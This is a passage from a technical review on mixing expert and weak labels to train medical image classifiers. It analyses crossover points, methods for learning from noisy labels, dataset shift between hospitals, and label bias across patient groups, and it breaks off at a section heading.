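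BiomedCLIP's own labels had the same error rate, and with them the AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. Expert labels alone gave an AUC of 0.832 with 50 cases and 0.868 with 100, so 50,000 real weak labels were less useful than 100 expert labels.

The table compares the two kinds of error in all three collections. The ranges cover the different numbers of expert labels in the mixture.

| Images | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
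|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 27.2% | 0.84–0.85 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Skin | 20.5% | 0.59–0.74 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | 28.3% | 0.62–0.63 | 0.58–0.60 |

On chest X-rays, random errors did more harm than BiomedCLIP's errors because most of the findings are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 correct positive labels and 277 false ones, so only about 5% of the positive labels are right. BiomedCLIP's labels were crude, but they tended to be positive for patients with something wrong. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm weak labels will do.

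### Where the crossovers fell

The pathology collection, PatchCamelyon, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue, half of which contain spread from breast cancer. The skin collection, ISIC 2019, covers eight diagnoses. The chest X-ray collection, ChestX-ray14, expands the one that Wang, Peng and colleagues assembled in 2017. It has labels for 14 findings and a "no finding" label.

Each cell below gives the average AUC over three training runs, first with expert labels alone and then with weak labels added. Pathology had 50,000 weak labels, and the other two had 5,000.

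| Expert labels | Pathology | Skin | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 → 0.846 | 0.555 → 0.584 | |
| 20 | 0.662 → 0.851 | 0.568 → 0.602 | |
| 50 | 0.832 → 0.846 | 0.622 → 0.599 | 0.532 → 0.622 |
| 100 | 0.868 → 0.851 | 0.656 → 0.604 | 0.539 → 0.620 |
| 250 | | | 0.591 → 0.622 |
| 500 | 0.922 → 0.844 | 0.812 → 0.672 | 0.641 → 0.626 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 → 0.857 | 0.854 → 0.733 | 0.673 → 0.628 |
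| 5,000 | 0.970 → 0.874 | | 0.746 → 0.671 |

Weak labels stopped helping once there were about 100 expert labels for pathology, between 20 and 50 for skin, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. With fewer expert labels, the gains can be large. The pathology network was little better than guessing when trained with only ten expert labels, and adding weak labels raised its AUC by 0.267.

Beyond the crossover, adding more weak labels did more harm. With 5,000 expert labels for pathology, adding 1,000 weak labels lowered AUC by 0.016, adding 5,000 lowered it by 0.033, and adding 50,000 lowered it by 0.096.

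A bigger network didn't help much. Xu and colleagues tried six designs with 8 million to 89 million parameters on the pathology images. With 50 or fewer expert labels, the best AUC for each design was between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's own 0.84, as one would expect if the networks were mostly learning to reproduce BiomedCLIP's labels.

The chest X-ray results differ widely between findings, which the average doesn't show. The next table gives the crossover, the smallest number of expert labels at which no quantity of weak labels helped. Xu and colleagues tested only six expert-label counts, so a crossover listed as 1,000 could be anywhere between 500 and 1,000.

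| Crossover | Findings |
|---|---|
| 50 | No finding |
| 250 | Hernia, fibrosis, atelectasis |
| 500 | Pleural effusion |
| 1,000 | Cardiomegaly, nodule, pleural thickening, emphysema, pneumothorax, oedema |
| 5,000 | Infiltration, mass, consolidation |
| Above 5,000 | Pneumonia |

The crossover tended to come later for findings that BiomedCLIP labelled well, but the relationship was loose. Oedema had the highest AUC of any finding when weak labels dominated training (0.789), yet its crossover was 1,000.

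For "no finding", the weak labels were worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.284. Xu and colleagues asked BiomedCLIP only whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal, then copied the "abnormal" score into all 15 outputs, including "no finding", which means the opposite. Reversing that one label would have given an AUC of about 0.72. An average can hide this kind of mistake. With 50 expert labels, adding the weak labels raised the average over all 15 outputs by 0.09 but made the classifier worse at recognising healthy patients.

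### A rule for deciding

Xu and colleagues turn the crossover into a rule that a developer can apply without fitting the formula:

1. Train a network on the expert labels alone and measure its AUC on expert-labelled validation cases.
2. Train the same kind of network almost entirely on weak labels and measure its AUC on the same cases.
3. Add the weak labels only if the second AUC is higher, and leave out any class for which it is below 0.5.

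The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 combinations of dataset, network, labeller and label counts, including all 30 where the effect was statistically clear.

This record is weaker evidence for the rule than it appears. Many of the combinations are far from the crossover, so their outcomes are obvious. In others, the prediction is partly circular. For skin images, the AUC in step 2 is 0.584, which is the grid's result for 10 expert and 5,000 weak labels. When the rule predicts that weak labels will help at 10 expert labels, it is comparing the same two numbers that define the outcome. The check also appears to use AUCs from the results grid, so it provides little evidence of how well the rule would work with the 10 to 50 validation labels that Xu and colleagues suggest. Even so, comparing the two networks before merging their training sets is sensible and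 takes little effort.

### How far do these results carry?

The training procedure gave every expert and weak case the same weight. With 1,000 expert and 50,000 weak labels, the expert cases made up only 2% of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A network trained this way will mostly fit the weak labels, so we would expect it to end up close to BiomedCLIP, as it did. A developer could instead give the expert cases half the total weight, or prevent any harm from the weak cases by giving them no weight. The crossovers therefore apply to training that weights all cases equally. The contrast between random and systematic errors is more reliable, since both conditions used the same weighting.

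BiomedCLIP, which dates from 2023, is also an old and fairly weak labeller. For skin images, Xu and colleagues used it only to label lesions as malignant or benign, although the networks had to separate eight diagnoses. Its AUC rose from 0.539 to 0.671 when a detailed description of the visual signs replaced a two-word description of each class. A stronger model, or a labeller that works from reports, could have a much later crossover, so developers shouldn't treat 100 or 500 expert labels as a general threshold.

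Some of the skin results also conflict. With 100 expert labels and BiomedCLIP's standard wording, weak labels lower the AUC by 0.051 in the main grid but raise it by 0.053 in the experiment on wording. The wording experiment's results imply an expert-only AUC of 0.531, compared with 0.656 in the grid. The two experiments may have used different networks, since the paper is inconsistent about which network design produced the grid's figures. The conflict makes the skin crossover of "between 20 and 50" less certain.

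The chest X-ray results have a deeper problem, because the labels that Xu and colleagues treat as expert labels are weak labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Using the collection this way is common. *TieNet* (2018), for example, describes a network trained with the same extracted labels as "ground truth". In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, reviewed 50 images for each label and counted the label as right if the finding was plausibly visible. Even by this lenient standard, only 60% of the pneumonia labels, 46% of the fibrosis labels and 14% of the emphysema labels were right. Most of the "emphysema" images showed air trapped under the skin, which radiology reports also call emphysema, rather than the lung disease. For pneumothorax, 90% of the labels were right, but 80% of those images contained a chest drain, a tube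 that doctors insert to treat the condition. Among images without a drain, 60% of the labels were right.

The chest X-ray experiment therefore compares two sets of weak labels, and the extracted set also supplies the test labels. Errors shared by the training and test labels, as described in the previous section, will favour the networks trained on the extracted labels. This probably makes BiomedCLIP's labels look more harmful than they are and makes the crossover appear too early.

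### Studies in which weak labels helped

In *Combining weakly and strongly supervised learning improves strong supervision*, Otálora, Marini and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade prostate cancer by the Gleason system, which scores how abnormal the tissue's structure looks. The expert labels were regions that pathologists had outlined on small tissue cores from Zurich. The weak labels were grades from the pathology reports of whole slides in a public American collection, with 171 slides used for training. They trained ten networks in each of three ways and measured agreement with the reported grades of 46 other slides, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

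| Training | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Expert labels only | about 0.30 |
| Weak labels only | 0.49 |
| Expert labels, then weak labels | 0.52 |

Much of the large gain over expert labels alone is due to the source of the slides. The expert-trained networks had a kappa of 0.69 on other cores from Zurich, so they had learned to grade cancer but did poorly on slides that looked different. The weakly labelled slides were of the same kind as the test slides. The test grades also came from reports, as the weak labels did, which further favours networks trained on weak labels. Adding expert labels to the weak ones gave a gain of 0.03 on 46 slides, which is small compared with the variation of 0.05 to 0.08 between training runs.

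*Effectiveness of Automatically Curated Dataset in Thyroid Nodules Classification Algorithms* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger evidence for using a large weak set. A radiologist picked 802 ultrasound images from 378 patients and labelled them from biopsy reports. Software trained on data from those patients then did the same for the whole archive and produced 5,228 images, with errors in about 17%. Networks trained on the automatic set had an AUC of 0.694 on 378 separate nodules, compared with 0.643 for networks trained on the radiologist's set.

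The radiologist's set had only 50 images of malignant nodules, compared with 258 in the automatic set, so its small-sample error was probably severe. The kind of label error may also have mattered. Both sets took their diagnoses from biopsies, and the software's mistakes could include matching a biopsy to the wrong image. Such mismatches depend less on the nodule's appearance than misdiagnoses do, so they are closer to random errors. A more accurate subset of 4,150 automatic images, with errors in about 12%, did no better than the full set (0.689). Yang and colleagues replaced the expert labels with weak ones rather than training on both, so their study doesn't show what mixing them would do.

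An earlier network trained on 2,556 expert-annotated images scored 0.70 on the same test, about the same as the network trained on 5,228 automatically labeled images. In this task, two weak labels seem to have been about as useful as one expert label, a far better ratio than BiomedCLIP's.

A classifier trained on weak labels can outperform the labeller that produced them. Yoo, Viggiano and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, searched clinical notes for patients whose smartwatch or similar device had detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They wrote eight rules, each for a different phrasing, and combined them with the method that Dunnmon and colleagues used for radiology reports. The combined rules found 72% of the relevant notes. A language model trained on up to 15,000 notes labelled by the rules found 81%, presumably because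 it had learned phrasings that the rules didn't cover. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the rules.

These scores are probably too high, because Yoo and colleagues used the 600-note test set to choose both the labeller and, by F1 score, the best snapshot of the language model from each training run. Only 105 of the test notes were positive, so the gain from 72% to 81% amounts to about ten notes. They also report that a model trained on 600 notes had an F1 score of only 0.48, to illustrate what hand labelling would allow. But those training notes had weak labels too, so the comparison shows the benefit of adding more weak labels and doesn't show how well a model trained on 600 expert labels would have done.

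### Training methods that reduce the harm

Developers can often keep some of the benefit of weak labels without all of the labeller's errors. A simple way is to train first on the weak labels and then on the expert labels, usually with smaller adjustments in the second stage. The network learns general features from the large weakly labelled set, such as what a lung or a rib looks like, and training on the expert labels then corrects how it uses them. Weak labels don't outnumber expert labels in the second stage because it uses only expert labels. With very few expert labels, though, the network may overfit to those cases. Otálora and colleagues used the opposite order because their weak labels came from the slides they cared about. Xu and colleagues tested neither order, so their crossovers don't apply to training in stages.

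Another approach is to train on both sets at once but control their weights:

loss = *w* × (average loss on expert cases) + (1 − *w*) × (average loss on weak cases).

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, *w* was the expert share of the cases. With 1,000 expert and 50,000 weak labels, setting *w* to 0.5 instead would make each expert case count as much as 50 weak ones. Developers can try several values of *w* and keep the one that does best on expert-labelled validation cases. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) treats weighting as a separate family of methods, and the weights can also vary from case to case.

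A developer can also discard the weak labels with the lowest confidence. On the pathology images, Xu and colleagues kept about half of BiomedCLIP's labels, which raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Beyond the crossover, this filtering improved the classifier's AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. With 20 or fewer expert labels, it slightly lowered AUC, because losing the extra cases hurt performance more than the cleaner labels helped.

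#### Correcting the loss

The transition matrix *T* from the first section offers a way to allow for known error rates during training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe a "forward" correction. The network first estimates the probability *p* that the patient has the disease. The procedure then converts *p* into *q*, the probability that the labeller would give a positive label:

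*q* = *p* × *T*(1, 1) + (1 − *p*) × *T*(0, 1).

Training compares *q*, instead of *p*, with the weak label. Once training ends, the developer removes the conversion and uses *p*.

The earlier labeller misses 10% of diseased patients and wrongly marks 2% of healthy ones as diseased. If the network gives a patient a 95% probability of disease but the weak label is negative, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that label, −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With the correction, the probability of a positive weak label, *q*, is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.86. A negative label then has a probability of 0.14 and a loss of 1.9. However confident the network becomes, the loss for a negative label can't rise above −ln 0.10, or 2.3, which limits how much one wrong negative label can affect a network that is confident and correct.

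A "backward" version applies the inverse of *T* to the losses, but Patrini and colleagues found that the forward version did better in their experiments. They also prove that if *T* is right and the errors depend only on the true class, then with enough data both versions lead to the same best classifier as training on correct labels.

In practice, a developer has to estimate *T*. If they have expert labels for some of the weakly labelled cases, they can count how often the labeller was wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a version of this "gold loss correction". Patrini and colleagues also give a method that needs no expert labels. They train a network on the weak labels, find a case that seems to be a perfect example of a class, and read off the probability the network gives each label. For disease, this method can underestimate the labeller's errors,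 because a perfect example of a pneumothorax is a large one, which the labeller is least likely to miss.

Systematic errors are a problem even when *T* is correct on average. If a labeller misses only the 10% of diseased patients who have the smallest lesions, *T* gives every diseased patient a 10% chance of a negative label. For those with the smallest lesions, the true chance is 100%, so the correction is far too weak for them.

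#### Limiting the loss and selecting cases

Robust losses limit the effect of a wrong label without needing *T*. For example, generalised cross-entropy replaces −ln *p* with (1 − *p*^*k*)/*k*, where *p* is here the probability that the network gave to the label. With *k* set to 0.7, the value Xu and colleagues used, the loss cannot exceed 1.43. However, the network also learns less from correct labels to which it gave a low probability.

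Co-teaching is meant to filter out wrong labels during training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise odd cases, so a wrong label usually has a high loss early in training. Two networks train side by side. In each small batch, each network selects the cases with the lowest loss and passes them to the other network, which learns only from those. If the developer believes that 20% of labels are wrong, each network eventually leaves out about 20% of the cases. Exchanging cases makes it harder for a network to reinforce its own mistakes.

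Selecting examples with low loss works poorly for systematic label errors, because a network can learn a mistake that a labeller makes regularly. If a labeller often marks small lesions as "healthy", the network can learn this early in training, and those wrong labels then have a low loss and pass the selection.

Xu and colleagues tested several of these methods on the skin images, with 1,000 expert and 5,000 weak labels. The AUC was 0.624 with ordinary training, 0.731 with generalised cross-entropy and 0.755 with co-teaching, but 0.854 with expert labels alone. The gains over ordinary training may be smaller than they appear, because ordinary training on the same numbers of labels had an AUC of 0.733 in the main grid.

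#### Separate outputs for each annotation source

The methods above treat a weak label as a faulty version of the expert label. A developer can instead treat it as the answer to a slightly different question, such as "would the report mention a haemorrhage?" The network then processes the image in shared layers and has a separate output for each annotation source (the people, software, hospital and protocol behind a group of labels). During training, each label, whether from a report or an expert, adjusts the shared layers and the output for its own source. The deployed classifier uses only the expert output.

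In the London brain scans, radiologists often left tiny old bleeds out of their reports, so the report output could learn to ignore them while the expert output learned to flag them. Separate outputs should help most when the label sources differ in their thresholds or habits. But the expert output learns directly only from expert labels, so it still needs a reasonable number of them. The shared layers may also never learn to detect a sign that doesn't affect the labels in the much larger weak set.

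### How these methods do on real clinical errors

Most methods for learning from faulty labels were developed on everyday photographs, often with errors that researchers added themselves. To test how well these methods work in medicine, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) built the LNMBench benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. It compares ten methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. In four of the datasets, the researchers replaced 20%, 50% or 90% of the labels with wrong ones, either at random or in ways that depended on the image. The other three, CheXpert and two collections of retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage, had errors from real labelling. In one retinal collection, DRTiD, community health workers supplied the training labels and experts agreed on the correct grades.

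The methods did well on some of the artificial errors. When half the labels on tissue images were wrong in ways that depended on the image, ordinary training ended with 57% accuracy and co-teaching with 87%. But Ma and colleagues gave co-teaching the true error rate, which developers rarely know.

Real errors were much harder. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary training and six of the ten methods, averaged over the last few training rounds.

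| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ (retina) | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 65.6% | 37.1% |
| SCE (robust loss) | 56.0% | 65.9% | 40.5% |
| CDR (restrains parameters that fit wrong labels) | 50.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| VolMinNet (transition matrix) | 47.5% | 54.2% | 28.6% |
| Co-teaching | 38.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| DISC (selects and relabels cases) | 45.2% | 54.0% | 31.4% |
| DivideMix (selects and relabels cases) | 41.1% | 54.0% | 21.2% |

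Of the ten methods, only SCE and CDR beat ordinary training on all three datasets. Two others beat it on DRTiD alone, although the paper's text mentions only one of the four that did so there. The comparison also depends on the choice of checkpoint. At each method's best checkpoint, ordinary training beat all ten on both retinal datasets.

LNMBench doesn't show how best to mix expert and weak labels, because the ten methods are given no information about which labels came from experts. They have to infer which labels are wrong from the training data alone. A developer with some expert labels has an easier problem, and can use that information directly by weighting expert and weak labels differently or training on them in stages.

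The selection methods did especially badly on rare classes. Suppose 1% of the training cases have a certain disease. Early in training, the network has learned little except how common each class is, so it gives every case about a 1% probability of that disease. Any case labelled with the disease then has a loss of about −ln 0.01, or 4.6, whether the label is right or wrong. Because the selection methods discard cases with high loss, they remove the correctly labelled cases along with the mislabelled ones, leaving too few examples for the network to learn to recognize the disease.

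Ma and colleagues observed this on skin images with 20% of the labels wrong. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled cases of the most common diagnosis but soon discarded every correctly labelled case of two rare ones, and its accuracy on both was zero. On DRTiD, co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades of retinal damage, which most need treatment. DISC had near-zero accuracy on every grade except healthy.

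Ma and colleagues then modified DISC, partly by giving each class its own threshold for keeping a case. Its accuracy rose to 57.2% on DRTiD, 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and 40.7% on CheXpert. These results are much better than the original DISC's, but only about one percentage point or less above the best simpler method on each dataset.

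## What if the expert and weak labels come from different hospitals or patients?

Expert labels often come from one hospital, where someone paid clinicians to produce them, and weak labels from another that had plenty of reports. The two groups of cases then differ in more than label accuracy. Among the public chest X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan compare, MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from inpatients and outpatients at Stanford, and PadChest from a hospital in Spain, with labels based on translated Spanish reports. Some diseases are also far more common in some collections than in others. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found oedema labels on 26% of CheXpert's frontal images but on only 1.2% of PadChest's.

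A network trained on a mixture can use any of these differences to predict the label, even one unrelated to the disease.

### Patients, scanners, prevalence and labelling rules

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify such differences by what causes what. A disease changes the body, and a scanner makes an image of the body. Some labels, such as a biopsy result, reflect the disease directly, while others depend on what someone saw in the image. Castro and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a mole can't change the biopsy result, but it could change a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph. Labels from radiology reports may be a mixture of the two kinds, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

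The table gives an example of four changes between sources, with the remedies that Castro and colleagues discuss.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients ("population shift") | One hospital's patients are mostly middle-aged and the other's are over 80 | Make sure the training cases cover both age groups |
| Image acquisition ("acquisition shift") | One hospital has a 3-tesla MRI scanner and the other a 1.5-tesla scanner | Standardise the resolution and brightness of the images |
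| Prevalence ("prevalence shift") | 40% of patients at a referral clinic have the disease, but only 5% in a screening programme | Reweight the cases |
| Labelling rule ("annotation shift") | One hospital counts a trace of fluid around the lung as an effusion and the other calls it normal | Relabel some cases under a single rule |

They also describe "manifestation shift", in which the same disease looks different from one dataset to another. For instance, cancers found by screening may be smaller than those found after symptoms appear.

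A change in prevalence alone is fairly easy to correct. Suppose an X-ray's appearance is six times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one. Where 40% of patients have the disease, the odds of disease before seeing the X-ray are 2 to 3. The X-ray raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Where 5% have it, the same X-ray raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 6 to 19, a probability of only 24%. A developer can adapt a classifier from the first setting to the second by weighting each diseased training case by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and each healthy one by 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. Without some correction, the classifier's probabilities will be wrong. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that decision rules tuned at one prevalence may also not suit another.

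Reweighting can't correct for a change in the labelling rule, because the two sources would give the same image different labels. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that such disagreements are the main obstacle to using chest X-ray classifiers on collections they weren't trained on. They trained networks on each of several collections and tested them on the others. The networks transferred well for enlarged hearts, oedema and effusion, but poorly for some other findings. Cohen and colleagues reason that a change in the images alone would not have affected the findings so unevenly.

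That inference is not conclusive, since some findings may depend more on image quality than others, but they also have more direct evidence. Other groups had relabelled some of the ChestX-ray14 images, and for pneumonia the F1 score between the original and new labels was as low as 10%, a disagreement that only the labelling can explain because the images were the same.

### A classifier that recognises only the hospital

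A developer might pool 1,000 expert-labelled cases from a hospital where 40% of patients have the disease with 1,000 weakly labelled cases from one where 5% do. If every weak label is correct, a classifier that can only tell the hospitals apart will give every patient at the first a score of 0.40 and every patient at the second 0.05.

The pool has 450 diseased patients (400 + 50) and 1,550 healthy ones (600 + 950), which makes 697,500 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient.

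| Diseased patient's hospital | Healthy patient's hospital | Pairs | Diseased patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 380,000 | Higher |
| First | First | 240,000 | Equal |
| Second | Second | 47,500 | Equal |
| Second | First | 30,000 | Lower |

If tied pairs count as half, the AUC is (380,000 + 143,750)/697,500, or 0.75. Within each hospital, all the scores are equal, so the AUC is 0.50 and the classifier is useless to the doctors there.

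Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Scoring each X-ray only by its hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

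| Training data | Pooled test cases | Mount Sinai only | NIH only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | | 0.802 | |
| NIH | | | 0.750 |

Training on data from both hospitals made the network hardly any better at finding pneumonia within either one, although the AUC of 0.931 looks like a large improvement.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. They built training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one cohort the hospitals had equal rates, and in others the rates differed roughly tenfold. Models trained on the unequal cohorts had higher AUCs on new pooled cases from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from a third hospital.

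Differences in labelling may have contributed to the original difference in pneumonia rates. The NIH labels came from rule-based software, while the Mount Sinai labels came from a text model that Zech and colleagues trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. Even when two hospitals have the same true prevalence, a network can learn the same shortcut if the labeller at one hospital misses half of the disease. The network can then match the labels better by lowering its score for every image from that hospital.

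Neural networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues' network identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Compton and colleagues trained a network on only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, and it correctly identified which of four collections the image came from 73% of the time.

### When adding a second hospital does harm

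Compton and colleagues also measured how often pooling does harm. For each disease label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They tested both networks on four groups, the diseased and healthy patients from each collection, and recorded each network's accuracy on its worst group. Adding the second collection lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from the added collection. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection.

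In 37 of those 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be predicted correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others, which suggests that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. But accuracy also depends on the decision threshold. The worst-group accuracies were very low, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia, presumably because the networks rarely gave diseased patients a probability above the threshold. Adding healthy patients lowers those probabilities further, so a better threshold might remove some of the harm.

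One remedy is to discard healthy cases from the collection where disease is rarer until both collections have the same prevalence. This improved on ordinary pooling in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat training on the original collection alone in only 33. Balancing can also waste a lot of data. In the two-hospital example, raising the second hospital's prevalence to 40% would leave its 50 diseased patients but only 75 of its 950 healthy ones. Weighting the cases instead would keep them all, but Compton and colleagues didn't test this.

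### Two sets of labels in the PANDA challenge

PANDA, a 2020 competition to grade prostate cancer on biopsy slides, combined training labels that two hospitals had produced by very different procedures. Entrants had to classify each biopsy as cancer-free or assign it a grade group from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most aggressive. The details below come from the competition's design document, *The PANDA challenge* (Bulten, Litjens and colleagues, 2020), and its published results, *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022).

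| | Radboud (Netherlands) | Karolinska (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Training biopsies | 5,160 | 5,456 |
| Patients | Hospital archive, 2012–2017 | Participants in a Stockholm study, 2013–2015 |
| Scanner makers | 3DHistech | Hamamatsu and Aperio |
| Source of training labels | Medical students read the pathology reports | One experienced pathologist graded the biopsies |
| No cancer | 19% | 35% |
| Grade group 4 or 5 | 34% | 13% |

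The Radboud labels are weak, while the Karolinska labels are close to expert labels but reflect one pathologist's habits. That pathologist also put pen marks next to the cancer on the slides. Unless someone removes the ink from the images, a network could learn to detect the ink instead of the cancer.

The organisers estimated the errors in the Radboud training labels by having students label the test biopsies the same way and comparing the results with an expert consensus. The grade group matched for 72% of biopsies. Kappa weighted by the size of the disagreement was 0.853, so most of the errors were probably small. The design document gives no such figure for Karolinska.

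Several leading teams removed or changed labels that differed greatly from their models' predictions. *Kaggle-PANDA-1st-place-solution*, by yukkyo and kentaroy47, describes how they did this for the winning entry. They divided the training biopsies into five parts and predicted the grades in each part with a network trained on the other four. They then removed biopsies whose label was too far from the prediction, using a separate threshold for each hospital. One version removed about 20% of the Radboud labels.

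This approach accounts for the two sources' different quality, but, like co-teaching, it can discard correct labels and keep wrong ones that the networks have learned. The winning entry also averaged several networks, so it is unclear how much the cleaning helped.

The organisers could judge such methods fairly because they set the test labels separately. For the Radboud test biopsies, three specialist pathologists graded independently and then reached a consensus over three rounds. For the Karolinska cancer biopsies, two pathologists graded each case and a third broke ties. If all three disagreed, the organisers removed the case, which probably made the test a little easier than clinical practice. The pathologist who graded the Karolinska training set also helped grade its test set, so both sets may reflect some of that person's grading habits.

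Recognising the hospital would have done little to improve an entrant's score on the final test. Cancer was more common at Radboud in the training data (81% of biopsies, compared with 65% at Karolinska), but more common at Karolinska in the internal test set (69%, compared with 53%). A network that had learned to associate Radboud slides with cancer would have lost points. Fifteen algorithms selected for further study had an average weighted kappa of 0.931 on this test set, so they can't have relied heavily on that shortcut.

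### When experts see only selected cases

Even within one hospital, the expert-labelled cases may not represent its patients. Developers tend to spend experts' time on positive cases, difficult cases, or cases where two labellers disagree. Routine care also skews the selection. Castro and colleagues point out that doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles contains few ordinary ones.

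The effect depends on how the cases were chosen. Choosing by diagnosis changes the prevalence, and choosing by image quality changes the range of images. Using both diagnosis and appearance can create a false association. For example, experts might review an X-ray if the report mentions a pneumothorax or if the image shows a chest drain. Almost every reviewed X-ray without a drain would then show a pneumothorax, while some of those with a drain wouldn't. A network trained on these cases would learn that a drain is evidence against a pneumothorax, although the opposite is true in the hospital as a whole.

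If the developer knows each case's chance of being selected for expert review, weights can correct the distortion. Each reviewed case gets a weight of one divided by that chance, so it also represents similar cases that nobody reviewed. For example, if experts review a random half of the cases with a positive weak label and a random twentieth of those with a negative one, the reviewed cases get weights of 2 and 20, respectively.

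| Weak label | All cases | Reviewed | Weight | Diseased among reviewed | Estimated diseased among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| Negative | 9,000 | 450 | 20 | 9 | 180 |

Without weights, the disease seems to affect 409 of 950 patients (43%), and the labeller seems to detect 400 of the 409 (98%). With weights, the prevalence is 980 in 10,000 (9.8%), and the labeller's sensitivity is 800/980 (82%).

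The weighted estimates depend heavily on the nine diseased patients with a negative weak label. If the random sample had included five such patients, the estimated sensitivity would have been 89%, and with 15 it would have been 73%. Reviewing more patients with negative weak labels would make the estimate more stable.

Weighting also works only if every kind of case had some chance of being selected. It can't make up for the loss of the disputed Karolinska biopsies, which had no chance of staying in the test set. If a clinician picks "interesting" cases by hand, nobody knows what each case's chance was. A simple safeguard is to have experts also label a random sample. *OpenBrain* (2026), which describes a release of machine-generated labels for brain MRI, bases its main comparison of patient groups on a random pool for this reason. It uses cases chosen for high or low risk of error only as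 a secondary check.

### Do weak labels contain more errors for some patients?

The clearest evidence concerns age. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino et al., 2024) tested four labellers, including CheXpert's and ChatGPT-4, on chest X-ray reports from two collections. Overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. But the average error rate was highest for patients over 80, at 15.8%, according to EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*.

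For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that CheXpert's labeller had marked "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Here too, the labels were least accurate for the oldest patients, those over 80. They were most accurate for patients aged 18 to 40, and accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

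"No finding" labels can be less accurate for older patients even if the labeller's error rates are the same at every age, provided that fewer of the older patients' reports are normal. Suppose the labeller marks 90% of normal reports and 20% of abnormal ones as "no finding" in both a young group and an old group. If half the young group's reports are normal, 82% of its "no finding" labels will be right. If only a fifth of the old group's reports are normal, 53% will be. Zhang and colleagues checked only reports labelled "no finding", so they couldn't measure the labeller's error rates on normal and abnormal reports separately.

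Evidence on sex and ethnicity is weaker. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that CheXpert's "uncertain" labels were not concentrated in any patient group and concludes that label error probably contributes little to differences in performance. However, labels not marked "uncertain" can also be wrong. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* used language models to label symptoms in clinical notes. The larger model had a precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) of 0.95 for both men and women. A much smaller model had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients, but some groups were too small for firm conclusions.

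Like other checks against reports, Zhang and colleagues' study can't reveal whether doctors miss or leave out more disease in some groups.

When one group's labels contain more errors than another's, the harm depends partly on how easily a network can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random 25% of one group's diseased patients were labelled healthy. When a network could distinguish the groups only with an AUC below 0.9, the errors caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the other group's correct labels outweighed them. When the groups were easier to distinguish, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy.

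A network can usually distinguish hospitals much more easily than patient groups, so it can learn one hospital's label errors without much correction from the other hospital's labels.

### Checking a mixture of sources

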